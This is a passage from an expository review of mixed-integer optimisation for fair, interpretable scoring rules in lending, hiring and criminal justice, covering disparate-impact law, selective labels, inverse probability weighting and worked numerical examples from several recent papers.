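*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) compared the two methods on eight hospital prediction tasks. FasterRisk had an average AUC of 0.68 and RiskSLIM 0.66, so giving up the certificate of optimality didn't reduce accuracy on average. RiskSLIM did better on some tasks, including kidney injury, where its AUC was 0.80 and FasterRisk's was 0.76.

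Chi and Birbil also offer a fast version of their method. It changes one weight at random, keeps every improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck. Their exact program for the credit data would need over a million yes-or-no variables, one for each borrower at each cutoff. The fast version found a two-feature score with the same net benefit of 0.0115. It did worse on the spam data, with an AUC of 0.919 against 0.951 for the solver's score.

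All these methods choose among features that someone has already defined. AgentScore, a system by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, uses language models to propose new ones, such as a ratio of two measurements or a decline from a patient's best result. Ordinary software tests each proposed feature on the data and discards those that predict poorly or duplicate others. A language model then assembles a short checklist in which each item counts for one point, and the software chooses the cutoff.

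AgentScore's average AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression. When a language model wrote the checklist without these tests, the average fell to 0.59, so the testing matters at least as much as the proposals. AgentScore's lead over FasterRisk may come from its richer features rather than a better search. A lender could likewise use a language model to suggest features and then an exact solver to choose the weights.

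An institution can also combine fast and exact methods by running a fast search first and giving the result to the exact solver as a starting point. The solver then either improves the score or lowers the limit on how much better any other score could be. The institution can stop when the remaining gap is too small to matter.

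## Building fairness requirements into the optimisation

An institution that measures disparity only after training a rule must either accept the rule or start again. Mixed-integer optimisation lets the institution state the fairness requirement in advance, so the solver considers only rules that meet it. Psychologists who design hiring tests had already worked on a version of this problem.

### Weighing job performance against adverse impact

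In 2007, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett proposed a way to weight several hiring tests when an employer cares about both the quality of its hires and adverse impact, meaning a lower selection rate for one group. Their method finds the Pareto-optimal weights, where improving on one goal means doing worse on the other.

Suppose an employer combines a written test with an interview. The test has a correlation of 0.45 with later job performance, the interview has one of 0.30, and their correlation with each other is 0.25. Minority applicants score one standard deviation lower on the test, on average, and 0.2 lower on the interview. If scores are normally distributed within each group and half of the majority applicants pass, these are the results:

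| Weight on test | Weight on interview | Correlation with performance | Minority pass rate | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.49 | 18% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 22% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 28% | 0.57 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 42% | 0.84 |

Using the test alone is worse on both goals than giving it twice the interview's weight. The other four rows are Pareto-optimal if neither weight can be negative. Moving from the most accurate weights to equal weights reduces accuracy only slightly and raises the minority pass rate by about a fifth. But only the interview alone reaches the four-fifths rule's ratio of 0.8, and it predicts performance much less well.

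The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If only 30 percent of majority applicants passed, the interview's ratio would drop to 0.78 and fail the four-fifths rule, even with the same weights.

### Counting mistakes by group

These calculations describe an idealised pool of applicants, while a mixed-integer program counts the people in the institution's records. For each past applicant, the program already has a yes-or-no variable that equals 1 if the rule misclassifies them. Adding up these variables for the good applicants in a group gives the group's number of false negatives.

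In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the rule rejected 24 of the 80 good applicants in group A and 16 of the 40 in group B. If FN stands for the number of false negatives, the equal opportunity gap is

FN_A/80 − FN_B/40 = 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

The 80 and the 40 are fixed, so this is a linear expression. To cap the gap at 5 percentage points, the institution requires the expression to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. If the rule still rejected 24 good applicants from group A, it could reject at most 14 from group B. To find the smallest possible gap, the institution adds a variable Δ, requires the gap to be no larger than Δ in either direction, and minimises Δ.

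The program can also limit the demographic parity gap or impose the four-fifths rule, because the number of people selected from group B is linear in the error counts. It equals 40 − FN_B + FP_B, where FP_B is the number of bad applicants selected from the group. The program can require a precision of at least 80 percent in each group, but the *difference* between two groups' precision isn't linear, because the number of people selected is in the denominator and depends on the rule.

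Minimising a gap can also lead the solver to record mistakes that the rule didn't make. This doesn't happen when the solver only minimises mistakes, because each false record would add to the total. But a solver minimising the gap could count eight correctly selected members of group A as rejected. This would raise group A's recorded false negative rate to 32/80, or 40 percent, and remove the recorded gap without changing any decisions. To prevent this, the program needs a second big-M constraint for each person, which lets it record a mistake only when the rule makes one.

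### Where smooth substitutes go wrong

Most software for training fair models replaces these counts with something easier to optimise, such as the gap between the groups' average scores. Suppose every good applicant in group A scores 3, while half of those in group B score 9 and the other half score −3. Both averages are 3, so the gap is zero, but a rule with a cutoff of zero would reject half of the good applicants in group B and none in group A. The averages can also differ when the rule treats good applicants in both groups the same. If all of them scored 9 in group A and 3 in group B, the gap would be 6 points, even though the rule would approve everyone.

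In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) explain that if an approximate method finds only a small improvement, a lender may wrongly conclude that a fairer model would cost it money. They also reject an earlier method that chooses at random from several models for each decision, because a refused applicant could get a loan by applying again.

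### Less discriminatory alternatives in American law

The legal reason to search for a fairer model comes from disparate-impact doctrine, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trace it to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about employment. A claim now has three steps:

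1. The plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

The law is vague about the third step. When Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, it didn't define an alternative practice but referred to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision that made these cases harder to win. It remains unclear how much extra cost a defendant must accept. Black and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search for alternatives, because they have the data and already try many models during development. Under federal guidelines from 1978, employers that validate a test are also supposed to look for alternatives with less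 adverse impact.

Federal agencies have since withdrawn support for the doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Since 1977, Regulation B had included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. The CFPB removed this test in an amendment that took effect on July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The agency argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no language about effects. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

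The amendment did not change the Act. Lower courts have found that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on this. It has upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the doctrine remains part of the employment statute. On October 29, 2026, two organisations sued to overturn the CFPB's changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, one of the groups representing them. It was the second such lawsuit. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have strict rules of their own. A lender therefore faces less risk from federal regulators than it did in 2024, but a borrower or a state could still bring a claim against it.

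### Searching every linear rule

Gillis and colleagues turn the third legal step into an optimisation problem. They start with the lender's current model, the baseline, and look for the linear rule with the smallest disparity that doesn't raise either error rate:

minimise Δ, subject to FNR ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂.

FNR and FPR are the new rule's false negative and false positive rates, and FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the baseline's. The lender can set the allowances ε₁ and ε₂ to zero or to small positive amounts.

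They limit the two error rates separately because equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal profit. If a default costs three times as much as a good loan earns, replacing ten wrongful refusals with ten bad loans leaves accuracy unchanged but loses the lender money. With loans of equal size, a rule that raises neither error rate can't lower profit.

The search can lead to *discovery*, where the solver finds a rule with a smaller disparity, or *refutation*, where it proves that no linear rule meets the limits or that none reduces the disparity by more than a negligible amount. If the baseline's gap is 6.2 points and the solver proves that no permitted rule can get below 5.5, the lender knows it could reduce the gap by at most 0.7 points. If the solver runs out of time, its best rule so far and its proven lower bound on the disparity can still support either finding.

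Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits using three public datasets, baselines trained with logistic regression and random forests, and three scenarios, including a tighter approval cutoff and a fall in repayment. They trained each baseline on 60 percent of the records, searched for an alternative on another 20 percent, and tested both on the rest. They gave the solver up to an hour for each audit, and it proved its result optimal in 14 of them, often within minutes.

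Their main example uses 10,459 records from FICO, the credit-scoring company. The disparity is between applicants with a thin credit file, meaning little credit history, and everyone else. Thin files aren't a protected characteristic, but lenders' internal audits use them as a stand-in for one. These are the results for the logistic regression baseline:

| | Gap in false negative rates | False negative rate | False positive rate |
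|---|---|---|---|
| Audit data, baseline | 13.9 points | 52.3% | 9.6% |
| Audit data, alternative | 3.3 points | 50.9% | 8.6% |
| New data, baseline | 10.2 points | 51.2% | 11.6% |
| New data, alternative | 2.3 points | 52.1% | 12.6% |

This was one of the four audits without a proof of optimality, so an even smaller gap may be possible. The comparison on the audit data is biased towards the alternative, because the alternative was fitted to those borrowers and the baseline was not. On new data the gap still fell by 7.8 points, but both error rates rose by about a point, so the new rule would no longer count as an alternative under the paper's strict definition.

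The disparity fell on new data in 15 of the 18 audits, which Gillis and colleagues present as evidence that the gains generalise. The limits on errors held up much less well. By the published figures, only two of the 18 alternatives kept both error rates at or below the baseline's on new data. The worst failures were on a set of 1,000 German credit records, where the solver fitted 56 features to about 200 borrowers. In one of these audits, the false positive rate on new data rose from 34.4 to 62.3 percent.

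A refutation covers only linear rules that use the same features and outcome on the same dataset. On the German records, no linear rule could match the random forest's error rates without some allowance. Gillis and colleagues count this as a refutation, but a different random forest might still have been fairer. These audits minimised gaps in false negative rates, while courts usually compare selection rates, and reducing one gap can leave the other large. A dishonest lender could choose the fairness measure on which its model is hardest to improve.

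### Why fairness can disappear on new data

A solver looks for the rule with the smallest measured gap, so it tends to choose one whose gap is small partly by chance. In the example of 200 applicants, the standard error of the gap in false negative rates is about 9 percentage points, so reducing the measured gap from 10 points to zero would be weak evidence of a smaller gap among future applicants. With 20,000 applicants, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

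Luck causes particular problems in court. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe an absurd rule that selects exactly the people in the training data who turned out well and everyone who applies after the model goes into use. The rule is perfectly accurate on the training data and has no disparity among later applicants, but no lender could use it.

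By the time of a lawsuit, there may be no unused data left to show that a rule works only on the data used to choose it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court can't rely on measured performance alone and must ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. A short linear rule has an advantage because its few weights can't encode the details of thousands of people.

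A lender can reduce the problem by testing the rule on held-out records and setting a stricter cap in training than it needs in practice. If the training cap has to be very strict, the lender probably has too little data to promise that the rule will meet the cap it needs.

### Combinations of groups

A rule can select men and women at the same rate, and older and younger people at the same rate, and still discriminate against older men. Suppose the four combinations of age and sex are equally large, and the rule selects 80 percent of younger men and older women but 20 percent of older men and younger women. It then selects 50 percent of each sex and each age group.

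The number of subgroups grows too quickly with the number of protected attributes to write a constraint for each one. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) includes a census dataset with 12 protected attributes and about 56 million possible subgroups. The paper's method starts with no subgroup constraints. Each time the solver finds a promising rule, a second mixed-integer program searches for the subgroup that the rule treats most unfairly. If the disparity exceeds the cap, the method adds a constraint for that subgroup. Across five census datasets, it never added more than 47 of these constraints.

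The fair rules were only modestly less accurate than rules trained without the constraints. They stayed within the cap on the training data and slightly exceeded it on new data, mostly by less than half. Adding a penalty for each feature removed about half the weights, usually with little effect on accuracy, so a rule can be reasonably short and still meet many fairness constraints.

The cap protects small groups less than large ones, because the measure multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. With a cap of 0.01, a subgroup containing 2 percent of applicants could have a selection rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate. Weighting by size has a statistical basis, since rates in tiny groups are unreliable, but those groups may include the people most at risk.

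### A fixed number of places

When an employer or college has a fixed number of places, it can apply fairness constraints directly to the people it would select. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, describes a college that gives equal weight to school grades and an admissions test. Its top 500 applicants include 150 women and 30 Black applicants, but it wants at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. Adding people from each group after scoring would mean using different criteria for different groups, which is legally risky. Cai instead looks for new weights, as close as possible to the original ones, that meet both targets. The college first allows each weight to move by at most 0.05, but no weights in that range meet both targets. It then widens the range and settles on 0.6 for grades and 0.4 for the test.

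Ties make this difficult because, when several applicants tie for the last places, whether the college meets its targets can depend on which of them it takes. With many protected groups, even checking whether some way of breaking the ties works is computationally hard (NP-hard), and finding fair weights is hard even with only two features. Cai gives efficient methods for cases with few places and few groups. Short point scores produce far more ties than Cai's fractional weights, so an institution that uses such scores should decide in advance how to break ties. Choosing among tied applicants by group would bring back the legal problem that the new weights were meant to avoid.

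Cai also measures how much the new weights reduce the quality of the selected applicants, by adding up their scores under the original weights. In a small example with five candidates and two places, the original total is 1.45. Under the new weights, two candidates tie for the second place, and the total is 1.425 if one is selected and 1.40 if the other is. The loss is therefore 1.7 or 3.4 percent, depending only on how the tie is broken.

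### When to stop searching

No solver can check every possible set of boosted trees or every neural network. A lender with a flexible model can instead retrain it many times with different random choices and keep the version with the smallest disparity. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) shows when the lender can reasonably stop retraining.

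The expected gain from one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After t models, with 95 percent confidence, that chance is at most

1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

A lender looking for a fairer model can train one model after another and keep the one with the smallest disparity. The chance that another model will improve on the best so far is at most 7.3 percent after 101 models and 1.0 percent after 1,001. If the best model so far has a disparity of 10 points, the improvement can't exceed 10 points, so the expected gain from another model is at most 0.73 points after 101 models and 0.10 points after 1,001. The lender stops when this limit is too small to justify the cost of training another model.

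The true gains usually shrink faster. On three public datasets, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, the gain from another model was only hundredths of a percentage point. Disparities often varied by about 20 percentage points across the models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5. But each model was trained on a sample of at most 3,000 people, and the results would probably vary less with a large bank's data.

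The guarantee covers only repeated use of one training procedure, and it assumes that the amount by which chance inflates the best model's measured results doesn't shrink as the search continues. A lender could meet the stopping condition without trying better features. A proof about linear rules has a similar limitation, but it covers every linear rule, not just those that repeated training happened to produce.

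### How lenders search in practice

Lenders mostly use much simpler methods. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most described removing one feature at a time and retraining the model, although several thought this no longer worked for complex models. Removing a feature can also hurt the group it was supposed to help, as in the example of the college that stopped reading essays. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

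Many lenders refused to give up any performance. One participant said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Some lenders let a model's performance fall by several percent over time before retraining it, but wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Business executives usually made the final decision. Participants said that regulators' inspections motivated this work more than lawsuits did, and federal regulators have now largely stopped looking for disparate impact. Black and colleagues did the interviews before Regulation B changed and spoke to nobody from smaller lenders, so practice may already be weaker than they describe.

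Exact fairness constraints are also hard to use because the solver needs data on each past applicant's group. The finished rule doesn't have to use group membership, but group data still influence its weights. Many lenders fear that this counts as disparate treatment, meaning decisions based on a protected characteristic, and keep such data away from the people who build models. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model without being allowed to see which disparity was the problem. Black and colleagues think lenders are wrong to treat any use of group data in development as illegal. But lenders' fear may grow, since the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

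Outside mortgages, lenders usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Blattner and colleagues did, so the real gap between groups may exceed the cap. Lenders have no comparable way to estimate characteristics such as disability.

Some legal departments accept a compromise in which developers train many models without group data and use that data only to choose among the finished models. A lender could similarly have software produce several hundred short point scores of nearly equal accuracy, then ask its compliance team to pick the one with the smallest disparity. That disparity would probably be larger than if the lender had put the fairness constraint in the optimisation, and the lender couldn't prove that no fairer score exists.

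## Learning from records that show outcomes only for those selected

A mixed-integer program can count a rule's mistakes only for people whose outcomes were recorded, and institutions usually have outcomes only for the people they selected. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels" for such data in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

Missing outcomes affect tests of a rule as well as its training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that researchers who compare models on existing records measure errors only among people already selected. The Give Me Some Credit data, for example, cover people who already had loans, and a score that ranks them well could still rank refused applicants badly.

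### Weighting the people who were selected

Suppose an employer received 100 applications and sorted them into strong and weak by CV:

| | Applicants | Hired | Did well | Success rate among hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Weak | 50 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Of the 50 people hired, 34 (68 percent) did well. This overestimates the share of the whole pool who would do well, because strong applicants make up 80 percent of the hires but only half of the applicants.

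Inverse probability weighting corrects the mix by weighting each hire by 1 divided by their chance of having been hired. A strong applicant had an 80 percent chance, so each strong hire counts as 1.25 people. A weak applicant had a 20 percent chance, so each weak hire counts as 5. The 30 strong hires who did well therefore count as 37.5 people, and the 4 weak hires who did well count as 20. If the employer had hired everyone, an estimated 57.5 per 100 applicants would have done well.

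The weights can change which linear rule looks best. Suppose Rule 1 misjudges four strong hires and Rule 2 misjudges two weak ones. Rule 2 looks better without weights, but with them it makes 2 × 5 = 10 mistakes per 100 applicants, while Rule 1 makes 4 × 1.25 = 5. A flexible model needs this correction less. If it learns that 75 percent of strong applicants and 40 percent of weak ones do well, both figures are right regardless of how many of each the employer hired. A linear rule usually has to accept mistakes on some people to avoid mistakes on others, so it matters how many applicants each record represents.

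Weighting makes estimates less precise. If one more weak hire had done well, the estimate would have risen from 57.5 to 62.5. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The result here is 32, so these 50 hires give only as much precision as 32 unweighted ones.

A fairness constraint can also fail without weights. Suppose an employer checks a new rule for equal opportunity:

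| People who would do well | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired in the past | 60 | 10 |
| Of these, the new rule selects | 54 | 9 |
| Rejected in the past | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, the new rule selects | 10 | 9 |

Among past hires, the rule selects 90 percent of each group, so the measured gap is zero. Among everyone who would do well, it selects 64 of 80 in group A and 18 of 40 in group B, a gap of 35 percentage points.

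### What the weights assume

Inverse probability weighting relies on two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call conditional exchangeability, is that among people with the same recorded features, selection was unrelated to how they would turn out. Suppose the ten weak hires had each impressed a recruiter in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Their 40 percent success rate would then overstate how well the other 40 weak applicants would have done. If only 10 percent of those 40 would have done well, the true figure for the whole pool would be about 45 per 100 instead of 57.5.

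The second assumption, called positivity, is that everyone had some chance of selection. If a bank refuses everybody with a credit score below 600, it has no borrowers who can represent them. Very small chances also make estimates unreliable, because a borrower who had a 1 percent chance of approval counts as 100 people.

Decision-makers often break the second assumption by agreeing with one another. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when there are no hidden reasons. When experts nearly always reject a certain kind of case, it proposes adding those cases to the training data with the outcome the experts expected. This helps if the experts are right, but it also adds any prejudice they share to the data.

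Retraining doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model with a positive weight on one feature accepts only people for whom that feature equals 1, and all of them do well. Retraining on those people alone pushes the weight to the highest value allowed, however the rejected people would have done. A lender using such a model would see a perfect repayment record and no sign that it was refusing good borrowers.

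### Testing a rule when there may be hidden reasons

An institution can test a stricter rule on its records without weighting them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. The company couldn't check the model's approvals of people the officer had refused, because they had no loans to repay.

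The institution can still calculate a range for a new rule's precision. Suppose the employer in the example considers a rule that selects all 50 strong applicants. It hired 40 of them before, and 30 did well. The other ten could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the rule's precision is between 60 and 80 percent. Weighting gives 75 percent, but that estimate is valid only if the employer had no hidden reasons for its choices. The range gets wider as the new rule accepts more people whom the employer used to reject. D'Amour explains that data from a randomised trial of two groups of loan officers can narrow the range. The more cautious group may provide the higher minimum for the number of borrowers who would repay, and the more lenient group the higher minimum for the number who would default.

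*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. If judges see more than the records contain, the data give only a range for this trade-off. An exact estimate requires that judges have no unrecorded reasons for their decisions and that everyone's chance of selection stay above some fixed minimum.

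Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges to deal with the problem that judges may act on reasons missing from the records. Suppose a court assigns 100 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90 people. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. A researcher takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and treats the 20 with the highest risk scores under the rule as if they had been detained. If only 7 of the remaining 70 missed court, the rule did better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and every outcome in the comparison is known. But the result applies to the rule combined with the lenient judge's ten refusals, which the judge may have made for good reasons that aren't in the records. The method also can't test a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

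### A linear rule for each stage of hiring

Jia and colleagues combine inverse probability weighting with mixed-integer optimisation to learn rules for selection in several stages, such as a CV screen followed by an interview. Each stage gets its own linear rule, which can use the features from that stage and from all earlier ones. The program chooses all the weights and cutoffs together, to maximise the precision of the final selection. The rules must meet these requirements:

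- No more than a set share of all candidates may pass each stage.
- At least a set share must pass the last one.
- Nobody who fails a stage may pass a later one.
- The disparity in the final selection may not exceed a cap, written η. The paper uses the equal opportunity gap, but other measures work too.

A person's weight is one divided by their chance of getting through every stage. Someone with a 50 percent chance of an interview and then a 40 percent chance of a job offer had a 20 percent chance overall, so they count as five people. Jia and colleagues estimate these chances with logistic regression on the past decisions.

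The program has a yes-or-no variable g for each past hire at each stage, which big-M constraints tie to whether the person's score is above zero. Adding up the weights of the people with g = 1 gives the estimated number selected. Precision is harder, because it is a ratio. If β is a person's weight, precision is the sum of βg over the people who did well, divided by the sum of βg over everyone. The program minimises the reciprocal of precision, f, subject to

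Σ βg² ≤ f × (Σ βg over those who did well).

Squaring g doesn't change its value when g is 0 or 1. The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, which a linear program doesn't allow, but the squares on the left give the constraint the shape of a cone. Cones are convex, so standard solvers can handle them efficiently. The result is a mixed binary conic program, in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1 and some constraints are cones. For the rule that selects all strong applicants in the hiring example, the weighted number selected is 50 and the number doing well is 37.5, so f is 1.33 and precision is 75 percent.

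Solvers also can't require a score to be strictly above zero, so Jia and colleagues introduce a small margin, ε. Anyone scoring above zero counts towards the maximum number selected, but only people scoring at least ε count towards the minimum. This ensures that the solver's rule meets the original limits on the weighted training data, though it may be slightly less precise than the best possible rule.

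The main theorem states the published program's fairness constraint without the division by each group's total weight that appears in the proof. The program also uses only past hires to estimate how many people would pass the first stage, although the employer has every applicant's CV and could count those who pass.

### What the simulation found

Jia and colleagues first tested the method on invented candidates. Both groups had the same distribution of true ability, and anyone whose ability was at least 1 would do well. The first-stage score measured ability with some noise and a slight bias against the minority. The second-stage score was half a point too low for everyone in the minority and half a point too high for everyone else. The old policy selected people by lottery, with better odds for higher scores. It had a precision of 68.57 percent and a disparity of 5.0 percentage points.

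The new rules could pass at most 70 percent of candidates at the first stage and had to select between 20 and 35 percent at the second. These are the results on new candidates without a fairness cap, averaged over five trials:

| Training candidates | Precision with weights | Precision without weights | Trials breaking a second-stage limit, with weights | Trials breaking a second-stage limit, without weights |
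|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 69.8% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 200 | 90.2% | 77.6% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 400 | 93.5% | 66.8% | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 800 | 95.0% | 51.3% | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2,000 | 94.7% | 16.1% | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 3,000 | 95.9% | 41.9% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Every unweighted rule broke a limit at one stage or the other. Past hires are stronger than the average applicant, so a cutoff that selects a fifth of them selects far fewer than a fifth of new applicants. Jia and colleagues filled the remaining places at random, which lowered precision. Random filling can't fully explain the precision of 16.1 percent, because roughly a quarter to a third of all the simulated candidates would do well, and choosing everyone at random should therefore have given a higher figure. The four-minute limit on the solver may have contributed.

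The fairness cap reduced disparity but also greatly reduced precision. With 800 training candidates and no cap, the weighted rules had a disparity of 0.174, more than three times the old policy's. Jia and colleagues report that a rule learned with a cap had a precision of 76.51 percent and a disparity of 0.031. That rule had higher precision and lower disparity than the old policy, but its precision was 18 points lower than without the cap.

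Precision and fairness didn't have to conflict this much. An employer that hired the top fifth of candidates on the first-stage score alone would have a precision of at least 80 percent and a disparity of about 2 percentage points, according to the simulation's formulas. The solver probably missed such rules because it had too little data. If about a third of the 800 candidates had been hired, the standard error of the measured disparity would be around 7 percentage points, larger than any of the caps tested (1 to 6 points).

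According to the paper's abstract, the experiments used datasets from a public repository, and precision improved by 11.6 percent while unfairness fell by 38 percent. But both figures match the relative changes for the invented candidates instead, where precision rose from 68.57 to 76.51 percent and disparity fell from 0.050 to 0.031.

### Results on census, credit and criminal records

No public dataset records a selection process with several stages, so Jia and colleagues simulated one. They took real records from the Adult census data, the German credit data and COMPAS, split the features at random between two stages, and simulated a biased selection process three times for each dataset. They trained the rules on 200 people, capped disparity at the old policy's level, and averaged the results over 20 trials.

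| Data | Precision: old policy | Precision: no cap | Precision: cap | Disparity: old policy | Disparity: no cap | Disparity: cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Adult | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Adult | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| German | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| German | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
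| German | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The capped rule had a smaller disparity than the old policy in all nine cases and was never less precise. The average disparity was 0.17 under the old policy, 0.14 under the uncapped rule and 0.10 under the capped rule. So a little under half of the improvement came from replacing a policy that the researchers had deliberately biased.

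The old policy is also easy to beat on precision. About 24 percent of the people in the census data were high earners, so its precision of 27 or 28 percent was hardly better than that of random selection. According to the published formulas, it would have accepted most candidates, while the new rules could accept at most 35 percent. Almost any sensible ranking improves precision when an institution accepts only the top third instead of most people. A fairer test would have compared rules that selected the same number of people.

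The tests show little about how well the method would work with real recruiters. In the simulated data, selection depended only on recorded scores and random chance, and everyone could be selected, so both assumptions behind the weights held by design. With 200 training candidates, four out of five weighted rules in the simulation broke a second-stage limit when applied to new people. The paper doesn't report how often this happened with the real records. An employer with a fixed number of places could avoid breaking the limit by ranking new applicants and taking the top scorers.

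Jia and colleagues chose linear rules to make decisions transparent, but they didn't test a flexible model with the same weights, so their results don't show how much linearity reduces performance. Their rules are also hard to read. The census data have 12 features, so the second-stage rule can have 12 fractional coefficients, in addition to those in the first-stage rule. An analyst could limit the number and size of the coefficients, as scoring systems do, but this might slow the solver, which already reached its four-minute limit with 3,000 candidates.

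### When the old rule left nothing to chance

Weighting fails if the old decisions came from a fixed formula. The Public Safety Assessment flags every defendant with at least four points for violence, so a defendant with five points had no chance of going unflagged, and the weight would be 1 divided by 0. Ben-Michael and colleagues (final version published in 2025) developed a way to relearn such a rule while guarding against the worst case.

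One study used 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County experiment, in which chance decided whether the judge saw the assessment. At each point total, comparing the cases in which the judge saw it (948 in all) with those in which the judge didn't gives the effect of seeing it on new violence. But the assessment flagged everyone with four or more points and no one with fewer, so the comparison can't directly show what would happen if someone with five points had no flag.

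To fill this gap, Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the effect changes gradually from one point total to the next. They limit the change by multiplying the largest jump between neighbouring estimates by a safety factor. Among unflagged defendants the largest jump was 1.6 percentage points, so with a factor of 3 the effect can change by up to about 5 percentage points per point on the score.

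Suppose that an unflagged assessment has no effect on people with three points, and a flagged one has no effect on people with five. Someone with five points is two points away from the nearest unflagged group, so removing their flag could raise the risk of new violence by up to 10 percentage points. If we count a flag as a loss of 1 and a new violent offence as a loss of 8, removing the flag avoids a loss of 1 and adds an expected loss of at most 0.8, so it is worthwhile even in the worst case. If a violent offence counts as 12, the added loss could be as high as 1.2, so the safe choice is to keep the flag. The real calculation also uses 80 percent confidence intervals to allow for sampling error.

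The researchers found that if a violent offence is considered up to seven times as harmful as a flag, the cutoff should rise from four points to at least six, even with a safety factor of 10. That would flag 95 percent fewer people. With a safety factor of 3, the method returns to the existing cutoff once a violent offence is considered 13 times as harmful as a flag.

They also used mixed-integer optimisation to relearn the whole-number weights behind the flag, keeping the same features and cutoff. This required the further assumption that each feature has a separate effect. At 80 percent confidence, the safe rule flags no one if a violent offence is counted as equally bad as a flag. If the offence is counted as at least 14 times as bad, the safe rule is the same as the original. Between these values, it gives fewer points than the original for a current violent offence and for earlier violent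 convictions.

These results assume that features have separate effects, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found some evidence against that. When they allowed pairs of features to interact, the safe answer was to change nothing. Some pairs always trigger the flag, such as a current violent offence and three or more earlier violent convictions, so there are no records of how such defendants do without the flag.

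### Why the safe answer often keeps the existing rule

The records show how the existing rule performs, but the method judges every alternative by the worst result that the data allow, so uncertainty counts against change. In return, if the assumptions are right, the chance that the new rule is worse than the old one is limited to about 20 percent at 80 percent confidence, apart from some additional sampling error. "Worse" here depends on how the policymaker weighs different outcomes, and a defendant might weigh them very differently.

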